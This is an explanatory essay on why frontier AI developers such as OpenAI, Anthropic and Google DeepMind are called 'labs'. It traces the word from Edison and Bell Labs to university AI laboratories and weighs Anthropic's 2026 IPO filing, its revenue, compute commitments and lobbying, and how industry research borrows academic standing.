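# Why frontier AI companies are called labs, how they are governed, and whether the name affects public trust

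## What does "AI lab" mean, and where did the term come from?

"AI lab" is the common informal name for an organisation that trains the most capable artificial intelligence models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, the Google subsidiary that makes Gemini. These organisations carry out scientific research, but they are also businesses with paying customers, sales staff and outside investors.

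On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and news reports and the company's own documents described it in different ways. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published by Fortune, explained the company's classes of stock under a summary line that began "The AI lab's IPO filing". *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (Revell, 2026), published by Fox Business the same morning, used "AI giant" and "tech giant" rather than "lab" in its headline and summary. Anthropic (2026) announced the filing under its legal name, "Anthropic, PBC". PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those its conduct affects.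 On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US securities law requires before such a sale, Anthropic entered industry code 7372, the federal category for prepackaged software.

These descriptions are compatible, but a reader who thinks of laboratories will compare Anthropic with Bell Labs or a university department, while one who thinks of software giants will compare it with Microsoft.

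### Three uses of "lab"

Merriam-Webster's first definition of *laboratory* is "a place equipped for experimental study in a science" or for testing and analysis. The word comes from the Latin *laborare*, to labour, and its first known use in English was in 1592. Merriam-Webster dates the short form, *lab*, to about 1868. Dictionary.com's definition also includes places that manufacture chemicals or medicines, so the word can cover production too. In all these senses a laboratory is a place, whereas a company is a legal person that can own places, employ people and owe money.

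In talk about AI, "lab" has three uses, and much of the disagreement over the word comes from people switching between them. It can mean a room or a team, as when a professor speaks of "my lab". It can also mean an industrial research laboratory, the standard term for a research unit that a larger company owns and funds, as the telephone company AT&T did with Bell Labs. The third use, which Fortune adopted, refers to a whole company. Asking who owns the lab helps tell these uses apart. A team belongs to a university or an employer, and Bell Labs belonged to its parent company. When the lab is the whole company, it belongs to shareholders, employs the sales force and signs the contracts.

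"Frontier developer" is the neutral term for an organisation that trains AI models among the most capable in existence. It applies to companies and charities, whether they are independent or part of a larger firm, and regardless of how much of their work is research. An organisation can stop being a frontier developer without changing anything it does, if others train much stronger models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses the term but sets its own legal threshold.

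### The company laboratory

The industrial research laboratory dates from the nineteenth century, and the Edison Papers, a documentary project at Rutgers University, credit Thomas Edison with helping to create it. He began in machine shops at his telegraph works in Newark, opened his most famous laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876, and moved to a larger one in West Orange in 1887. According to *National Jewels*, a history of early commercial laboratories, Menlo Park was a business that aimed to produce a new invention every ten days, and Edison did not believe in inventing things he saw no market for.

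General Electric (GE) opened its research laboratory in 1900 and hired Willis Whitney, a chemist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to run it. The GE laboratory grew from 8 employees in 1901 to 555 in 1929, according to figures from the historian G. Bowker reproduced in INCOIS's *Industrial research establishments of the USA*. By 1931 some 1,600 American companies had laboratories, with almost 33,000 employees between them.

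In *The Age of Industrial Laboratories*, Martin identifies three features that set many corporate laboratories apart from the rest of the firm. Firms often kept the laboratory strictly separate from production and staffed it with credentialed scientists and engineers. They typically shielded it from pressure for short-term profit, assuming the corporation would still exist decades later to use the results. Martin treats this as a pattern with exceptions. In the early 1950s, the Radio Corporation of America kept its research tied closely to production, which helped it manufacture transistors. Kodak encouraged its scientists to publish but drew what they called a "silver curtain" of secrecy between departments.

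Bell Labs, which AT&T set up in 1925, came closest to the academic ideal and gave the word "lab" most of its prestige in industry. The National Academies' *Industrial Laboratories and Research in Condensed-Matter and Materials Physics* lists eleven contributions from company laboratories that won Nobel Prizes between 1932 and 2000. Bell Labs had a part in six of them, including the transistor and the discovery of the cosmic microwave background. The same report puts GE, IBM's Watson laboratory and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), founded in 1970, in this class, and says their parent companies could afford them because each dominated its market. AT&T had a monopoly over the American telephone network. Martin adds that Bell's spending on basic science helped in some ways to hold off government regulators. The director of DuPont's fundamental research programme, which began in 1927,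 expected it to improve the firm's public relations as well as its products.

Corporate labs that gave scientists academic-style autonomy had mostly disappeared by the time anyone called an AI company a lab. *Industrial R&D in transition* (Anderson and Butler, 2009) reports an American Institute of Physics study whose researchers interviewed more than 130 people at 15 companies. Interviewees remembered posts at Bell Labs, GE and IBM as having the prestige and autonomy of academic appointments, without the teaching. One GE researcher's first manager had spent 30 years at the company without visiting a business division. From the 1980s on, GE made its scientists seek money from the business units, IBM required them to have a "story" about how their work might one day make money, and AT&T lost the monopoly that had protected Bell Labs. The study also found that the old autonomy was not typical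 of the other laboratories it covered, so the picture of the company scientist left alone to think comes from a few famous labs in one period.

Through all of this, "lab" kept its second meaning. Bell Telephone Laboratories was a separate corporation, but AT&T and its manufacturing arm owned it, and customers who wanted a telephone dealt with the telephone company.

### The AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford

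The phrase "AI Lab" comes from universities, where it was a proper name. In 1959 John McCarthy, who had introduced the term "artificial intelligence", and his colleague Marvin Minsky started a small AI group at MIT. *A Marriage of Convenience*, by Chiou, Music and colleagues, reports that in 1963 the group joined Project MAC, an effort to bring together MIT's computing researchers, and took roughly a third of the project's money from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The group and the project never fully merged, because they differed in mission and culture. The Computer History Wiki's *MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory* records that the group split off in 1970 as an independent laboratory, usually called "the AI Lab". It merged with MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science in 2003, according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Versus Neural Networks*.

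McCarthy left for Stanford in 1962 and founded an AI laboratory there, according to the online history *MIT AI Lab*. For decades, a computer scientist who mentioned "the AI lab" most likely meant a university group funded by public grants. The phrase therefore had academic associations before companies adopted it. This does not prove that companies borrowed it on purpose, since researchers who moved from universities into industry may have kept the word they were used to.

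### The corporate AI groups of the 2010s

DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google Brain followed in 2011 inside X, Google's division for speculative projects. Facebook created Facebook AI Research in 2013 and put Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, in charge of it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. From then on, all three were research units within much larger firms, and the word "lab" fitted them as it had fitted Bell Labs.

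The term "lab" fitted Google Brain, except that Martin's first feature, strict separation from production, was weak there from the start. By Google DeepMind's own account, Google Brain set out to explore how AI could transform Google's products, and its research came to underlie the systems that rank search results and place advertisements.

OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, both without a parent company. The research group was the entire organisation, so nobody needed to distinguish the lab from the firm around it. When each later built a business, it grew inside the same organisation and under the same name. This plausibly explains how "lab" came to cover whole companies without anyone having to decide to extend the word. The usage was still changing in 2021, when Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* called OpenAI "the leading research-lab-turned-for-profit",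 implying that it used to be a lab. Five years later, Fortune used "the AI lab" for a company preparing to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

Who first called a whole company an "AI lab" is unknown. Merriam-Webster's entry for "laboratory" doesn't list a sense that means a company, so it gives no date for that usage. The writer Robin Sloan (2026) says in *You don't have to tell them "labs"* that he would "love to know" how the usage arose, but he offers no first instance. Sloan thinks DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all once really labs and have since become ordinary companies, a judgement that depends on what they now do.

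### What the developers call themselves

In *From the AI company storybook*, a critical essay on the industry's stories about itself, Dahlgren claims that the leading AI companies do not want to look like companies and "call themselves AI labs". The companies' founding statements and pages only partly support this.

The clearest support comes from Google DeepMind's page about itself, which describes the organisation as a union of "two of the world's leading AI labs", Google Brain and the original DeepMind, and calls the DeepMind of 2010 a "research lab". Both phrases refer to the past, however. For the organisation formed by the 2023 merger, the page uses "a single, focused team" and "a team of scientists, engineers, ethicists and more". In its early years, DeepMind summed up its purpose as to "solve intelligence", according to Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?*, a profile from when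 it had about 140 researchers. This scientific ambition doesn't indicate what kind of organisation is pursuing it.

OpenAI called itself a company from the start. OpenAI (2015) introduced it as "a non-profit artificial intelligence research company". A nonprofit may not distribute profits to owners and must serve a stated charitable purpose. The founders emphasised that their research would therefore be free of financial obligations, and that they would encourage staff to publish. They hoped to grow into "a leading research institution". They also hoped that the goal and the structure would matter most "to the best in the field", which suggests they were writing partly for other scientists. A slightly later version of OpenAI's website kept almost the same description and gave a full-time staff of 60 researchers and engineers. By 2021 OpenAI had dropped "non-profit" and called itself a "research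 and deployment" company, a phrase it kept for years afterwards.

Anthropic has changed its wording least. Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" when it announced its first $124 million of investment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". In mid-2026 *Making AI systems you can rely on*, the company's page about itself, opened with the same description and had a heading further down that began "AI Companies are One Piece". The web announcement of its stock market filing that October still included the description. In November 2026 its home page used slightly different wording, "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier", and named the company's legal form, public benefit corporation, directly below.

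In these formal statements, OpenAI and Anthropic call themselves companies, but they always use the word "research", which may have much of the effect that critics attribute to "lab". Executives and recruiters may well say "lab" every day, though, and a study of interviews and job advertisements could show that Dahlgren is right about ordinary speech.

How a company describes itself also depends on its audience. A stock market filing is written for investors, who want to know about revenue and risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company". In 2015, OpenAI had no shares to sell but wanted to attract scientists, and its announcement that year emphasized publication and freedom from financial pressure.

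Company names vary even more than descriptions. Some include the word "lab". Thinking Machines Lab is an independent company founded by former OpenAI staff, while Meta Superintelligence Labs is a division of Meta, the owner of Facebook. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) also mentions World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, and Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which LeCun started after he left Meta. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has "research" in its legal name, which translates as Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the French company Mistral AI have neither "lab" nor "research" in their names.

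Dahlgren finds "researchy" overtones even in names such as DeepMind and Meta AI, and jokes that OpenAI "almost sounds like a real non-profit". OpenAI was a nonprofit when it took the name, so the name cannot have been chosen to disguise a business, whatever impression it gives today.

### What journalists and commentators call them

Press usage has changed as the organisations have, though not at the same pace. When OpenAI began, Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, called it a "research center" in the headline and a "non-profit research company" in the text, the latter being close to OpenAI's own description. By 2026, business readers needed no explanation of "AI labs". Axios' guide to the industry, *The labs and the buzzwords behind AI's big bets* (2026), opened by saying that "several AI labs" dominate the conversation among investors,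 and its next sentence called them "the key firms": Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

A month later, in April, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* reported an expert's opinion that Google and Microsoft have an advantage over "frontier labs" because they communicate better with the public. This contrasted Google with the labs, although the March article had counted Google's AI division as one of them. Both usages make sense if "lab" means Google DeepMind in the first article and a young company without an older business behind it in the second. But someone who read both articles could not tell from them whether Google counts as a lab.

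Other reporters do not use the word. O'Brien, writing for the Associated Press, refers to "leading developers like Anthropic and OpenAI". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) identifies the two companies by their products, as "the ChatGPT maker" and "the Claude developer". Using "lab" is a choice, since journalists covering the same companies, and in one case the same document on the same day, used other terms. A handful of articles cannot show which term is most common.

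Werner gave a practical reason for using "lab" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned with AI risk write. Replying to a proposal to drop the term, Werner argued that "AI company" is too broad because it also includes a firm that resells ChatGPT behind a new interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind form an obvious cluster, Werner argued, and "lab" at least indicates that major research happens there. This is a good argument for having a special term, but a weaker one for choosing "lab", because "frontier developer" identifies the same cluster without describing it as a place of science.

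### Legitimacy and trust

Sloan objects that "lab" elevates the companies' work "while also projecting a kind of innocence". These two claims concern different attitudes.

The claim about elevation concerns legitimacy, the general belief that an organisation's conduct is proper and that it deserves its standing. The claim about innocence concerns trust, the willingness to rely on an organisation's competence, honesty or good intentions. Someone may consider banks legitimate and still doubt what a particular bank says about its fees. A person may also trust a developer's ability to build a powerful model but be unsure of its intentions. Surveys sometimes ask about these things separately and sometimes combine them in one question, so a figure for "trust in AI companies" means little unless the reader knows what respondents were asked.

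Werner and Sloan also disagree on a testable point. If "lab" mainly conveys information, people who read "AI lab" instead of "AI company" should expect more research from the organisation but otherwise judge it much the same. If Sloan is right, they should also think better of its motives. Researchers could test this with a survey experiment that randomly assigns the wording each respondent sees, so that differences in the answers can be attributed to the wording. Sloan, Dahlgren and Werner argue from the word's associations, and none offers such data.

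## Are the leading developers still laboratories?

Werner's defence of the word was a reply to Sawyer's *Stop calling them labs* (2025), which Sawyer called "kind of a rant" and wrote in one sitting, without sources. Eighteen months later Sloan made much the same case in four short paragraphs. Both argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind began as laboratories, or something close, and have since become ordinary companies that build and sell products. They say the old name makes the companies sound harmless, so outsiders should stop using it.

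Sloan and Sawyer object to "lab" as the name for the whole company. Sloan grants that the companies have labs inside them, and Sawyer says that many of their employees could correctly claim to work at one.

### The argument and the replies

Nobody in the forum discussion disputed that the name once fitted. Sawyer had attributed it to "some combination of marketing and historical accident", noting that people never called Facebook, Amazon, Apple or Netflix labs, though all four employ many researchers. A commenter answered that those four earned revenue almost from their first day. OpenAI and DeepMind spent their first few years on open-ended research with few obvious commercial uses, such as training neural networks to play video games, and the commenter thought "lab" suited them about as well as it suited Bell Labs. Sawyer agreed, and regretted the word "accident". If the name described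 what the organisations did at the time, we need not suppose that anyone chose it to mislead. Anthropic's case is less clear, since it had outside investors from its first year and Amodei spoke of concentrating on research only for the near term.

Sawyer argues that the leading developers are now product companies, since laboratories do not release software that attracts hundreds of millions of users and billions in revenue, hire "armies of lobbyists", or compete for tens of billions in outside investment. Sloan thinks that anyone hiring "Growth Account Executives" is a company. A forum commenter replied that scientific experimentation is still a major part of the developers' work, as one would expect in a laboratory. That is true, but a company can sell a great deal and still run many experiments.

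In reply to another commenter, Sawyer brought up drug makers, which both do research and sell products. A pharmaceutical company may have high-security biology laboratories and employ scientists in them, but the public calls it a pharmaceutical company, or part of "Big Pharma", rather than a "frontier medicine lab". This is Sawyer's best argument, because it shows that people ordinarily name such a firm after its business even when it does all the research that a defender of the word "lab" could point to.

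It is less certain whether "lab" sounds harmless. One commenter associated it with mad scientists and with something that escapes, an association that people who want to warn about AI might welcome. Another suspected that people say "lab" because the developers seem to be making a new kind of organism and prodding something that most of them do not fully understand. Sawyer was willing to accept "evil mad scientist labs" but thought "lab" alone was more reassuring than frightening. Sawyer wrote that laboratories that handle dangerous germs or nuclear weapons have a reputation for danger, while computer labs do not, and that the word would be less objectionable if AI developers faced real regulation or were government projects. Each of these views is one person's impression of the word, and a commenter who expected "labs" to produce kinder judgements added that such intuitions are not very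 reliable.

Sloan accepts that the companies can call themselves whatever they like for marketing and recruiting, but sees no reason for anyone else to "collaborate with that project". Replying to Sawyer, Barnett and Addison defended the word "lab" because, like Werner, they found it useful for distinguishing the developers from the many other firms that call themselves AI companies. One reply gave the example of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software. Sawyer answered that any agreed word would make that distinction, even "AI bananas", and suggested "frontier AI company" or "company making foundation models" (large general-purpose models on which others build). The reply was that "AI lab" has momentum that "AI bananas" lacks, and that the developers do at least run experiments.

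Sawyer also admitted that the word "lab" on its own now brings OpenAI to mind. Among specialists it has become a label that describes little. Sawyer objects that specialists also use it this way when writing for other people, who may take it literally.

Neither post gives figures showing how far the developers have turned into product companies. The relevant evidence would be where an organisation's income comes from, how much of its money and staff goes to research, who uses its products, and how much it lobbies.

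### Where the money comes from

Bell Labs was a laboratory by Sawyer's tests, but largely because AT&T, the telephone monopoly that funded it, did the selling, fundraising and lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to do this work for them, so they do it themselves, which counts against them under the same tests however much research they do.

Payments from customers covered about 96% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile that draws on the company's amended stock market filing, puts revenue for that period at $33.2 billion, about thirteen times the figure for the same months of 2025, and the operating loss at $1.26 billion. Charges for use of the models brought in 79% of the revenue and subscriptions the rest. Businesses are the main customers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*,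 reports 11,900 customers each worth more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of the revenue comes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers.

Investors' money pays for growth. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each, with trading on the Nasdaq to begin the next day. At that price, the 956 million shares the company itself was selling were worth about $79 billion. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion on hand, which is consistent with the company covering most of its expenses from sales.

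The industry code is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, still lists 7372, the code for prepackaged software. The form takes a single "primary" code, so the entry classifies only the company's main business.

OpenAI sells much the same things as Anthropic. Sacra reports that OpenAI has aggressively cut its prices for software developers and begun testing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a low-priced subscription.

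Google DeepMind comes closest to the arrangement at Bell Labs. Google builds Gemini into its search engine, office software, phones and browser, and offers it to businesses through Google Cloud. Users and paying customers deal with Google, much as callers dealt with AT&T. Sloan still groups DeepMind with the other two, arguing that it has taken on Google's ambitions in AI.

Sloan also doubts that any lab inside these companies works with "anywhere near the distance from practicality that Bell Labs maintained". Competition may explain this. AT&T's subscribers could not switch to a competitor, whereas many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work to whichever has the better model at the time. Competition also pushes prices down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's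 revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Anthropic has also committed to heavy spending regardless of what its researchers discover. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total of its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with half due before 2031. Tully examined seven of the contracts, together worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. A company with commitments this large needs each new model to sell soon after it is finished.

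### How much of the work is research

Anthropic's spending and headcount totals do not separate research from commercial work. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of its operating costs. Sacra points out that this spending covers more than serving customers' requests, but chips that train a new model can later answer paying users. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, including both scientists and account executives.

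Anthropic ties computing closely to sales in one of its own measures, "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by the cost of compute. According to Tully, revenue did not cover that cost in the last quarter of 2025 but was about twice the cost by the second quarter of 2026. The ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter. The measure would be of little use to a university department, because computing that led to a discovery but no sale would count only as a cost.

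Research is still central to the business. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. In the amended filing, Rijo reports, Anthropic says it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that the company is considering a rule that people must review and approve some research tasks its models now carry out automatically. If models do a growing share of the research, a count of human researchers will understate how much research is done.

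The commenter who stressed experimentation was right that there is a lot of it, and Sloan is right that it is close to the product. Research at Anthropic lacks the strict separation from production that Martin described, because the researchers study and improve what the company sells. Bell Labs physicists could spend years on work of no use to the telephone network, whereas someone at Anthropic who finds a better way to train Claude has improved the company's next product.

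Some of Anthropic's research is less closely tied to sales. Sacra mentions an internal life-sciences laboratory and describes a project in which about 950 copies of Claude searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped to identify an enzyme system whose function is still unknown. Anthropic reports no significant revenue from such research, but it also uses the laboratory to test tools that it hopes to sell to drug makers and research institutes.

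Ranking the four organisations by their share of research would require a comparable breakdown for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence. An organisation can also do research without publishing it, and publication matters more for academic standing.

### Users and lobbyists

Sawyer wrote of hundreds of millions of users, already a large number for a laboratory. By August 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and the Gemini app more than a billion monthly users, according to Sacra. Claude's audience is smaller, with some 40 million customers below the $100,000 mark, but Anthropic also advertises to the general public, including a campaign around the 2026 Super Bowl that promised to keep Claude free of advertisements.

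OpenAI and Anthropic have quickly increased their lobbying from a low base. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google spent about $6.5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies spent a record $3.17 million between them in the second quarter, more than half of their total for the half-year.

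Lobbying spending kept rising over the summer. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company. Gold's headline uses "AI labs" even though it is about lobbying, so lobbying evidently does not stop a journalist from using the word.

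"Armies of lobbyists" is an exaggeration, judged by spending. Anthropic spent about 0.02% of its revenue on lobbying in the first half of the year. Lobbying is also the weakest of the four criteria, because universities lobby Congress too, and a research institute with no products might reasonably try to influence a law on AI. But it does show that the two companies now look after their own political interests, which AT&T did for Bell Labs.

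### Newer developers

Some younger firms are harder to classify because they have raised large sums and sold little or nothing. In January 2026 TechCrunch's *A new test for AI labs* proposed a five-level scale for any company that makes a foundation model. The scale measures how hard the company is trying to make money, whether or not it succeeds. Level 5 is for companies already making millions of dollars a day, level 4 is for those with a detailed plan to become "the richest human beings on Earth", and level 1 is for those whose aim is something like self-fulfilment.

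TechCrunch puts the established developers in the top tier. Anthropic easily belongs there if revenue is the test, since it took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter. The newer firms vary, and their founders include veterans of large technology companies and celebrated researchers whose commercial aims are unclear. Investors have provided so much money, and asked so few questions about business plans, that a new firm can more or less choose its own tier. Some may grow as large as OpenAI, while others may "putter around doing interesting research", as the article puts it.

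That freedom resembles what AT&T gave Bell Labs, but it depends on investors' patience instead of a telephone monopoly. Patience is less secure, because investors eventually want a return and a founder who needs more funding has to ask them for it. A low position on the scale therefore reflects a firm's present intentions and may not last. The scale also doesn't measure how good or how open the research is. TechCrunch calls companies at every level "labs", which matches the usage Barnett and Addison defended, in which a lab is a firm that trains its own models, whatever it plans to do with them.

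Critics of the word "lab" most often make an exception for Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024, planning to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. That plan would put it near the bottom of TechCrunch's scale. Sloan, who calls the company "mysterious", concedes that it "might indeed just be a lab". Sloan is right to be cautious, because a firm that discloses little about its spending, staff and prospects can look like a laboratory simply because there is no evidence that it is anything else.

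### Which meaning fits which organisation

All of these organisations contain groups that can accurately be called labs, in the sense of a room or a team, and Anthropic's life-sciences laboratory would meet a dictionary definition. "Lab" can also mean a research unit that a larger company owns and funds, which describes Google DeepMind. It resembles Bell Labs in ownership and income, though its work is much closer to its parent company's products.

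The word "laboratory" no longer describes OpenAI or Anthropic as a whole. Both depend on selling products to very large numbers of people in competition with other firms, and "lab" describes their origins and only part of their current work. "Software company" is also incomplete, because it omits that their next product depends on research whose outcome is uncertain. The nearest comparison is Sawyer's drug makers, which people still call companies even though they would fail without their laboratories.

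SSI may be the only company here that is a laboratory as a whole. Sawyer would probably disagree, and reserves the term for academic groups and for organisations such as FAR.AI, Redwood Research and METR, which are all nonprofits that study the safety or abilities of AI systems. But profit cannot be what separates laboratories from other organisations, because Bell Labs belonged to one of the most profitable companies in America. A better test is whether the organisation has to sell what it makes to keep going, and SSI, on its founding plan, does not have to yet.

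## How does a commercial developer gain the standing of academic science?

The leading developers would still look much like scientific institutions even if nobody called them labs. Between them, they publish papers, employ former professors, fund university research and win prizes.

In universities, scientific standing depends partly on four checks. In peer review, experts who had no part in the work read it before a journal or conference accepts it. In replication, other people repeat the work to see whether they get the same result. Disclosure of interests tells readers who paid for the work, and freedom to publish means that an employer or funder cannot suppress a result it dislikes. Universities often fall short on all four. But a company can make its work look academic without accepting any of these checks.

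### Papers, preprints and company reports

A developer that submits a paper to a conference or journal faces the same peer review as a university. Researchers at Google Brain went through this process in 2017 to publish the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Reviewers at the main AI conferences are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, so a famous employer should not help. Replication is less certain, because it depends on whether the company releases its code and data and whether anyone else can afford the computing power.

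A preprint is a paper posted online before peer review, or instead of it. Academics post them routinely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, almost a quarter of them in preprint repositories. A company preprint is therefore not unusual, but it has had no outside check until someone reviews or repeats the work.

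Developers also publish reports on their own websites, such as the technical report that accompanies a new model. These are laid out like papers, with named authors, numbered sections and charts, but no independent referee reviews them, and they often leave out what a replication would need. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four had fully open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. The company's name on the cover does show readers the main interest behind a report.

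### Professors, grants, sponsorship and prizes

Professors who join a company bring reputations they earned under academic checks, but those checks do not cover their work at the company. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) found that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. Among new AI PhDs from North American universities, the share going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

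A professor with a joint appointment, such as LeCun at Facebook and New York University, keeps a university post while working for a company. University rules protect the freedom to publish university work, while the company's contract governs the rest, so the professor may be free to publish one project and need permission for another. Company and university researchers also write papers together. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba produced the most joint papers at leading conferences. These papers go through ordinary peer review and normally list every author's employer.

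University research funded by a company grant still goes through peer review, and journals generally require authors to name their funders. Freedom to publish depends on the contract, which may give the company a right to see results first. Disclosure is incomplete when a company provides computing time or access to a model instead of money, and a count of grants will miss this support.

A company that sponsors a conference buys publicity and a chance to recruit. At NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, a sponsor could reach about 26,000 people in 2025. Sponsorship involves no scientific check, and the programme committee chooses papers separately, so a sponsor's logo is not evidence of the quality of its research.

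Scientific prizes are harder to buy than other forms of academic standing. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. The other half went to David Baker, a university biochemist, for designing new proteins. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The prize kept the academic checks, because an independent committee judged published work that other scientists had tested in their own laboratories. DeepMind's half honours one line of research, but the prestige extends to the rest of the company's work.

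### Three kinds of legitimacy in one report

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a much-used review of research on organisations, distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because it is useful to them, and moral legitimacy when they judge that it does the right thing. Cognitive legitimacy requires no judgement, because people find the organisation easy to understand and take it for granted. Reinecke and Bommel describe cognitive legitimacy as a largely subconscious process in which people assign an organisation to a category they already have.

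OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, an April 2026 report on which jobs AI might change, arguably makes all three kinds of appeal. Its pragmatic appeal is that it offers data to help workers, firms and policymakers prepare. It also makes a moral appeal to public service, as OpenAI presents the transition as something society can shape and wants the benefits to reach more than "a select few".

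The cognitive part came mostly from the people who wrote about the report. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) called it a "paper", a "study" and "research". National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* called it an "insightful new paper from OpenAI's research group". Both named OpenAI, so neither hid the company's interest. But OpenAI released the report directly, and a reader who thinks of it as a study may assume it has been through the usual checks.

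The report may still be right. According to Morningstar, its economists estimated that 18% of US jobs are at relatively higher risk in the near term, and that even these are more likely to be reorganised or to grow than to be lost outright. They also found that people in the most exposed jobs already use AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as people in less exposed ones. Outside economists can dispute the job-risk estimate using public employment data. If the finding about AI use relies on OpenAI's own usage records, they can repeat it only with the data OpenAI releases.

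### How much AI research comes from industry

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. On 20 standard tests of AI performance, companies, alone or with universities, held the lead 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. The researchers attribute this to money, data and computing power. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. That year, US government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

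Since then, industry has continued to produce most notable models, but its share of papers has fallen. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone and one to academia alone. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list doesn't cover every model. Academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%, excluding those whose authors' affiliations were unknown.

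Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. They infer that companies now publish fewer papers, but the conferences grew from 1,206 papers a year to 12,026 over the decade, so the share could fall even if companies published as much as before.

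The share of AI papers with industry funding has also risen. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) puts it at 0.6% in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures are far below the 38% that Ahmed and colleagues found because they are based on who funded a paper, not where its authors worked.

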